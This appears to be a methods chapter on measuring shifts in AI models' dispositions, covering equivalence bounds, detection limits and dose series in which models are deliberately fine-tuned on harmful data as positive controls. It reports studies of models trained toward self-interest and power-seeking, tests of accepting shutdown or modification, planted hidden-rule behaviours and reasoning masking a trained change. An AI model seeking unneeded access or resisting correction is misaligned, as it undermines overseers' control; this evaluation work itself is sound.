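Suppose the 30-item test gives a shift of −1.0 points with a standard error of 2.74. The shift is far from significant, but the model may still have changed. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, from −5.5 to +3.5 points.

Kaplan summarises such a result with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Here it is ±5.5 points, so a change of up to 5.5 points remains possible. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the claim combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one that the change is not below −5.5 points and one that it is not above +5.5.

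To draw a conclusion from the bound, the tester must compare it with a tolerance, the largest change that wouldn't matter. With a tolerance of 5 points, this test has found neither a change nor equivalence. The tester should choose the tolerance before seeing the data, since afterwards it is easy to pick one large enough to show equivalence, such as 6 points. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference and says that it was not fixed before the measurements. If only a fall in the disposition would matter, the tester needs only the lower end of the interval.

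The minimum detectable shift can't replace the equivalence bound, because it describes the test before the results are in, while the bound also depends on the result. An observed shift of +5.0 points in the same test would not be significant either, but its 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 9.5. Reporting that "the test could detect 7.7 points and found nothing" would then suggest that the true shift is at most 7.7 points, when the data are still compatible with 9.5.

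Showing equivalence takes slightly more items than detecting a shift. To have an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged model has shifted by less than 5 points, the standard error has to be at most 5 / 2.93, or 1.71 points. With a standard deviation of 15, that takes 78 items. If the model has shifted by a point or two, the test needs more items.

These numbers are realistic for disposition tests. In the comparisons that Kaplan lists as typical, the smallest shift that two batteries of 30 items could detect ranged from 2.5 to 11.3 points. A developer who reports no change from a test of that size has often ruled out only a fairly large change.

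### Two null results with their limits

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studied AI agents whose software tools sometimes returned wrong results in the expected format. A monitor flagged suspicious results and listed other tools the agent could try, which raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The researchers then ran several controls to test, for example, whether a detailed warning worked better than a general one and whether warnings did harm when nothing was wrong. Most of these controls showed no difference.

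Panthi and Abdelfattah used simulations to estimate the smallest effect each of these controls had an 80% chance of detecting. It was 17 to 19 points for the controls with 114 pairs of runs and 23 points for one with 50 pairs. They conclude that the null results aren't evidence of equivalence. The controls could have missed a difference of 10 points, which would be large relative to the main effect of 17 points.

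Their figures also show why a tester should report the interval as well. In the control with no faults, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, and the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points. That is much too narrow for a test that can detect only shifts of 17 points or more. The result changed in ten pairs, five in each direction, for which the formula for yes-or-no results gives a minimum detectable shift of about 7.8 points. The simulation probably assumed noisier results than the control produced. For the control with 50 pairs, 18 of which changed, the formula gives 24 points, close to the simulated 23.

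*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely a model's choices follow expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. A score near zero means the model chooses at random, and a higher score means it picks the best option more reliably. Helzner tested whether the score falls as the sampling temperature rises, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and bets with urns.

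For GPT-4o on the insurance claims, the score fell by 24.6 for each unit of temperature (90% interval −52.4 to −6.7). For Claude the estimate was −2.9 (−42.9 to +30.8). Helzner calculated that the Claude test could have detected only a slope of about 36 or more, roughly 12 times the estimate and half of Claude's average score, so even an effect as large as GPT-4o's would have been too small to detect. Helzner therefore calls the result an inconclusive null, and says the same of Claude's urn result because its interval is also wide (−52.2 to +19.6).

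The limit of 36 is lower than the minimum detectable shift would be. Helzner would be 95% sure of the direction at a slope of 36, but this limit doesn't allow for chance making the estimate smaller. The interval implies a standard error of about 22, so the minimum detectable shift, usually 2.8 standard errors, would be about 60.

When Helzner compared the two insurance slopes directly, the probability that GPT-4o's was steeper was only 0.82, which is too low to conclude that temperature affects GPT-4o but not Claude. Likewise, if a test finds a preference in the old version of a model and none in the new one, the tester has to calculate the difference between the two versions, with its own standard error, before reporting that the preference has gone.

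## Testing the readout on models changed by a known amount

A small minimum detectable shift shows that a readout is steady, but a steady readout may not measure the disposition. A kitchen scale with a stuck needle shows the same weight whatever is on it. Similarly, two fully locked versions of a model give the same readout even if their dispositions differ.

Laboratories check a scale with known weights. A tester can check the readout in a similar way by deliberately changing copies of a model, each by a known dose, and finding the dose at which the readout starts to move. The dose is often the share of harmful examples in the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). A copy whose disposition certainly differs serves as a positive control. If the readout misses that difference, a result of no change between two other versions is little evidence that their dispositions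 are the same.

### The procedure

1. Sample the unchanged model twice and compare the two samples. The true difference is zero, so this null test shows how much difference noise alone produces.
2. Fine-tune one copy on harmless data and use it as the reference, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.
3. Fine-tune further copies at several doses, keeping the questions, the number of examples and the amount of training the same.
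4. Repeat at least one dose with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.
5. Test every copy directly on the behaviour in its training data. If the training didn't take effect, a flat readout shows nothing about the test.
6. Run the disposition test on all the copies with the same software and settings.

Kaplan carried out all six steps in a preprint from October 2026. Another language model scored the copies' open-ended replies, so the figures may not hold for forced-choice tests.

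### Kaplan's dose series

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. The main set of 30 items measured self-interest by whether a model declined resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't need. Each item had six paraphrases, and the readout was the share of replies in which the model declined. A second set of 30 items tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a third contained 35 harmful requests.

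The training data consisted of 6,000 medical questions with answers, all unrelated to the test questions. The answers were all correct for the reference copy, and a growing share of them were subtly harmful across the other copies. Earlier research had found that training on one narrow kind of harmful data can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics.

The null test covered 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

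The models' own randomness accounted for 73–96% of the noise variance, and the scoring model for 2–16%. A forced-choice test doesn't need a scoring model, but by these figures removing it would lower the minimum detectable shift by only 1–8%.

For self-interest, the minimum detectable shift was 3.2 points with Qwen's reasoning on (75% copy against the reference) and 8.0 points with reasoning off (25% copy against the reference). A tester who looked only at these two numbers would choose the test with reasoning on.

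Change in self-interest, in percentage points relative to the harmless fine-tune, and share of harmful answers to new medical questions, from Kaplan:

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 0% | 25% |
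| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

The medical answers show that the training took effect, though only barely with reasoning on. The copy trained on 75% harmful data gives the clearest comparison. With reasoning on, its self-interest score fell by 1.2 points, and the equivalence bound was 2.9 points. The score of a second copy, trained with another seed, fell by 2.3 points. With reasoning off, the first copy's score fell by 30.4 points, although its weights were the same.

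An average over many dispositions can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful copy's self-interest score fell by about 18 points, but its overall score fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

### The smallest detectable dose

The dose series makes it possible to express the detection limit as a dose. With reasoning on, the detectable shift of 3.2 points lies between the shifts at 75% and 90% harmful data. Linear interpolation gives:

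75 + 15 × (3.2 − 1.2) / (8.7 − 1.2) = 79% harmful data

With reasoning off, the detectable shift of 8.0 points lies between the shifts at 25% and 50%:

25 + 25 × (8.0 − 4.7) / (15.0 − 4.7) = 33% harmful data

The noisier setting is more sensitive. Its readings vary more than twice as much as the other setting's, but the same training shifts them much further at most doses.

These limits are approximate. Readings are noisier further from the top of the scale, and the interval at 90% with reasoning on (−13.6 to −4.2) implies a detectable shift of about 6.7 points. Allowing for this extra noise in both settings gives limits of about 83% and 36%. Kaplan also trained no copies between 75% and 90%, and most doses had only one training run. With reasoning on, most copies ran on different rented servers from the reference, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers.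 None of these problems is large enough to eliminate the difference between the two limits.

A ceiling explains part of the gap, but not the missing shift at the 75% dose. With reasoning on, the reference copy gave the desired answer 96.6% of the time, so a small change in preference barely moved the rate. With reasoning off, the 75% dose lowered the rate from 87.8% to 57.4%, a fall of 1.68 in log-odds. The same fall in log-odds from 96.6% would have brought the rate down to 84%, and the test would easily have detected that 12-point drop.

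At 100% it explains much more. The shifts of 12.1 and 42.9 points look very different, but in log-odds they are 1.65 and 2.18.

### Does reasoning hide the disposition or belong to it?

Kaplan concludes that the training changed the model's disposition and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the 75% copy's self-interest shift from −20.9 points to −4.7, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning off. An operator who switches reasoning off to save money would therefore get the changed behaviour.

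Readings of the model's internal activity also rose with the share of harmful data. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had made 71% of its full shift. But these readings came from the prompt, before any reasoning, so they would naturally match the answers the model gives directly. They also responded to fine-tuning in general. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful content shifted it further, but did not make the model's behaviour more self-interested.

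The model rarely reasoned its way to a self-interested conclusion and then gave an acceptable answer; in the 75% copy, it did so in 6 of 349 replies. "Hiding" therefore seems the wrong word, because it suggests that the direct answer shows what the model is really like and that reasoning covers it up. If a disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, then a model that reasons before it acts and declines the extra access has kept its disposition in that setting. Similarly, we don't usually say that a person who is tempted, thinks it over and refuses is hiding a disposition to accept.

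One experiment suggests that deliberation is only part of the explanation. Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots. The shift at 75% was −22.9 points with no reasoning, −14.9 with filler and −4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The filler's effect is uncertain because it clearly differed from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons. If real, the effect would be consistent with the training, which contained no reasoning, having mainly changed how the model answers directly. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test this.

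It is safest to treat results with and without reasoning as separate measurements and report both. In a forced-choice test, label probabilities read straight after the question could show a change that users of a reasoning model never see, while picks sampled after reasoning could miss a change that appears when someone turns reasoning off.

### When more training had less effect

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, ran a dose series on a task closer to a forced choice. Each scenario describes an operational decision with at least one option that benefits both people and nature, and at least one that does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. The model must commit to an option within 16 tokens. Each scenario appears at six levels of pressure, from neutral wording to instructions to ignore side effects and threats to decommission the model.

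The test used three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each trained with a different dose of texts about outcomes that are good for people, the biosphere and AI systems together. The lightest dose was plain training on these texts. The middle dose gave extra weight to words relevant to the decision and added stories about repairing harm. The heaviest dose also quadrupled the rank of the adapter, the small set of added weights that training adjusts, so that the adapter had more capacity to change the model.

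| Copy | Harmful choices at the highest pressure | Harmful-choice score, all levels | Same score with free-text answers | Change in log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17 of 22 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0 |
| Lightest dose | 1 of 22 | 0.004 | 0.095 | +2.09 |
| Middle dose | 4 of 22 | 0.027 | 0.205 | −0.11 |
| Heaviest dose | 7 of 22 | 0.086 | 0.232 | +0.83 |

The score is roughly the average rate of harmful choices over the six levels. It clearly separates the trained copies from the untrained model. Among the trained copies, however, a tester who used the score to judge how much training each had received would rank them in reverse order. Neither blanket refusal nor lost ability explains the result, because all four models went ahead in 16 scenarios where that was the right choice, and each answered 42 of 50 general knowledge questions correctly.

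The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence that training had an effect. Three copies have only six possible orders, so an exact reversal would occur by chance one time in six. The reversal also appeared with free-text answers and under a system prompt that told the model to use environmental language but follow the business numbers. These tests used the same three copies, though, so they can't show whether retraining at each dose would give the same order.

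Small technical changes also moved the results. A newer version of a software library lowered the untrained model's score from 0.250 to 0.196. That drop of 0.054 is not much smaller than the 0.082 difference between the lightest and heaviest doses. Running the middle copy at higher numerical precision cut its harmful choices at the highest pressure from 4 to 1, the same number as the lightest copy. Northen and Wang therefore claim the reversal only for models scored with the same software.

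The last column of the table, which is the closest to a log-odds readout, compares the log-probabilities of two fixed continuations on a different set of scenarios. One continuation commits to the sustainable option and the other to the harmful option. On this measure, the middle copy moved slightly toward the harmful option, although it chose far better under pressure than the untrained model did. A tester who relied on this readout alone could have concluded that the middle dose had done nothing useful.

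### What a dose measures

A dose describes what the trainer did to a model, which doesn't show how much the model's disposition changed. In the ecological study, the dose combines several changes to the training recipe, ranked by how strongly Northen and Wang expected them to affect the model. A heavier recipe may have produced a weaker disposition, in which case the readout was accurate even though it fell as the dose rose.

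Kaplan's dose is easier to interpret because only the harmful share changes, but the effect of a given dose still depends on the model and the type of harmful advice. Training Llama entirely on risky financial advice moved its self-interest score by 41 points, compared with 31 for harmful medical advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, financial advice moved the score by 6 points and medical advice by 12. Putting 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's prompt, without any training, had no detectable effect on self-interest.

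A better scale is how much each dose changes the behaviour the tester trained. With Qwen's reasoning off, harmful medical answers rose steadily from 8% to 54% as the self-interest shift grew from 4.7 to 42.9 points. If the trained behaviour rises with the dose but the disposition readout doesn't, the readout may be faulty, or the training may not have spread to that disposition. If neither rises, the doses were probably not what the tester intended.

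### Steering and scaling as doses

A tester with access to the model's internals can steer it by adding to or transforming its internal activity as it answers, instead of retraining it for each dose. The tester can vary the strength of the intervention continuously, so it is easy to create many doses near the detection limit. But the same strength setting can produce a strong trait in one model and a weak one in another.

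In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrate steering strength against behaviour. They steer the model at several strengths, have a judge model score its open-ended replies for a trait from 0 to 100, and fit a rising curve to the average scores. To reach a target score, such as 60, they read the required strength off the curve and test it on new questions. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

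Across seven traits and three models, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points for requests within the range of each curve. Only 14 to 22 of the 28 requested levels per model were reachable. Strong steering can also make replies incoherent, so Jin and colleagues scored coherence separately. They had to measure the curve again after further training of the steering component.

This method suits a forced-choice test because the tester sets the dose using the judge's scores, independently of the letters the model picks. The tester still has to check that steering hasn't just made the model favour one letter, the way Dong and colleagues' training mainly made models favour the word Yes.

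Scaling the trained weights is another option. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, study models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. They mix the original weights with the trained ones:

mixed weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The mixture is the original model at q = 0 and the fully trained model at q = 1. It is meant to keep a test model close to the original in other respects. A tester could also use several values of q as doses, all from one training run. The behaviour may not grow in proportion to q, so it needs to be checked in each mixture.

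Wang and colleagues also show why testers should check more than whether a trained model has the planted behaviour. They examined 80 published models trained to give yes-or-no answers by a hidden rule. On average, these models kept only 86% of the original model's score for general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. A forced-choice readout could respond to this damage instead of the disposition. Testers should therefore check general ability at every dose and confirm that the planted behaviour appears only where it should.

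### When the positive control fails

A null result from a readout is inconclusive if the same readout misses a difference that is known to exist. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) applied this rule to what a model represents internally before it chooses. The model chose between two paths through a small invented network of states. Sion trained a probe, a small decoder that takes the model's internal activity as input, to identify how the path not taken would continue. The probe was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

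Sion classed the null result as inconclusive because the probe had missed a separate accuracy requirement. It had to identify a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. It reached 0.399, which is far better than the 0.083 expected from guessing but only half the required level. The null result may therefore reflect a weak probe rather than a lack of information in the activity.

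After collecting more data and moving the probe to another layer of the model, Sion repeated the test. Sion chose the layer using only the positive control, so the choice couldn't favour a particular answer to the main question. The control now reached 0.886, and accuracy on the path not taken was 0.521, still not significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.18). This null result is more informative because the same probe had passed its controls. Sion still treats it as exploratory and doesn't conclude that the information is absent.

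*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a positive control that failed. The study tested whether a model's internal pattern for refusing requests overlaps with its patterns for moral content. As a control, it measured how much the moral patterns overlap with one another, which should be a lot. The overlap was 0.40–0.47, below the baseline of 0.557, the 95th percentile for random patterns.

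Patterns that were certainly moral also scored low, so a low score for the refusal pattern couldn't show that refusal is unrelated to morality. At that point in the prompt, the model's activity varied in only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random patterns overlapped a lot. The same control worked elsewhere in the prompt, so its result depended on where it was run. A control in a forced-choice test should therefore use the same format, client and reasoning setting as the comparison it supports.

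### Using the procedure with forced choices

Northen and Wang's study combines constrained choices with a dose series. However, it compares the trained copies with the untrained model rather than with a harmless fine-tune, has one training run per dose, and doesn't report swapping the order of the options.

To apply the whole procedure to a counterbalanced test, a tester should train the copies on open replies, without lettered options or any of the test items. Otherwise, a copy may learn to favour a letter. On the test items, the unchanged model should have few position locks and few choice rates near 0% or 100%, so that training can shift its choices in either direction.

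For each dose, the tester should report the content preference, the combined bias and the share of locked items. If only the bias changes with the dose, the training has affected how the model uses the labels. When the null test uses label probabilities, two runs on the same machine will give almost identical numbers, so the tester should do the second run on another server or another day to show how much variation the software adds.

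Suppose each extra 25% of harmful data in the dose series lowers the model's preference for the target by 0.4 in log-odds. Two tests each have 30 items, with 40 picks per item, and differ only in the model's combined bias.

| Harmful share | Content preference | Target rate, no bias | Target rate, bias of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 69.0% | 51.6% |
| 25% | 0.4 | 59.9% | 50.7% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
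| 75% | −0.4 | 40.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | −0.8 | 31.0% | 48.4% |

Both tests would pass a null test, but the unbiased test can detect a dose of about 16%, while the biased test needs about 48%. The biased test looks more precise because its minimum detectable shift is smaller. If the change is the same on every item, that shift is 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 points for the unbiased test, as calculated earlier.

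Such a series takes fairly little compute with forced choices. It might include the unchanged model, a harmless fine-tune, four doses and a second seed for one dose. Sampling answers to the full test twice on each of these seven models takes 16,800 single-letter replies. Reading label probabilities instead takes 420 runs for one pass over all seven. Testing with reasoning both on and off doubles either figure, and label probabilities after reasoning also require several samples of the reasoning.

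### Reading the results together

A positive control is most informative when its effect is about as large as the smallest change that would matter. If a readout responds only to a model trained entirely on harmful data, it can detect a large change but could still miss a moderate one.

For example, with Qwen's 75% copy and reasoning on, the null test passed, the readout responded at 90% and above, and the interval stayed within a tolerance of 5 points. These results support the claim that the model's answers after reasoning changed by no more than 5 points, but no claim about the same model with reasoning off.

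The table shows what to conclude from comparing an old version with a new one. A dose is relevant if it changes behaviour by about the smallest amount that would matter.

| Null test | Positive control | Interval for the change between versions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many false differences | Any result | Any | No verdict until the tester finds the fault |
| Passes | Training had no effect on the trained behaviour | Any | The control is unusable and needs retraining |
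| Passes | Readout doesn't respond | Includes zero | Inconclusive, because the test may be blind |
| Passes | Readout doesn't respond | Excludes zero | The answers changed, possibly through bias or format |
| Passes | Readout responds only to large doses | Within the tolerance | No large change in this setting, but a moderate one is possible |
| Passes | Readout responds to a relevant dose | Within the tolerance | No change that matters in this setting |
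| Passes | Readout responds to a relevant dose | Includes zero and extends beyond the tolerance | Inconclusive, and the test needs more items |
| Passes | Readout responds to a relevant dose | Excludes zero and extends beyond the tolerance | The disposition changed, possibly by enough to matter |
| Passes | Readout responds, but not in the order of the trained behaviour | Excludes zero | The model changed, but the size of the shift doesn't show how much |
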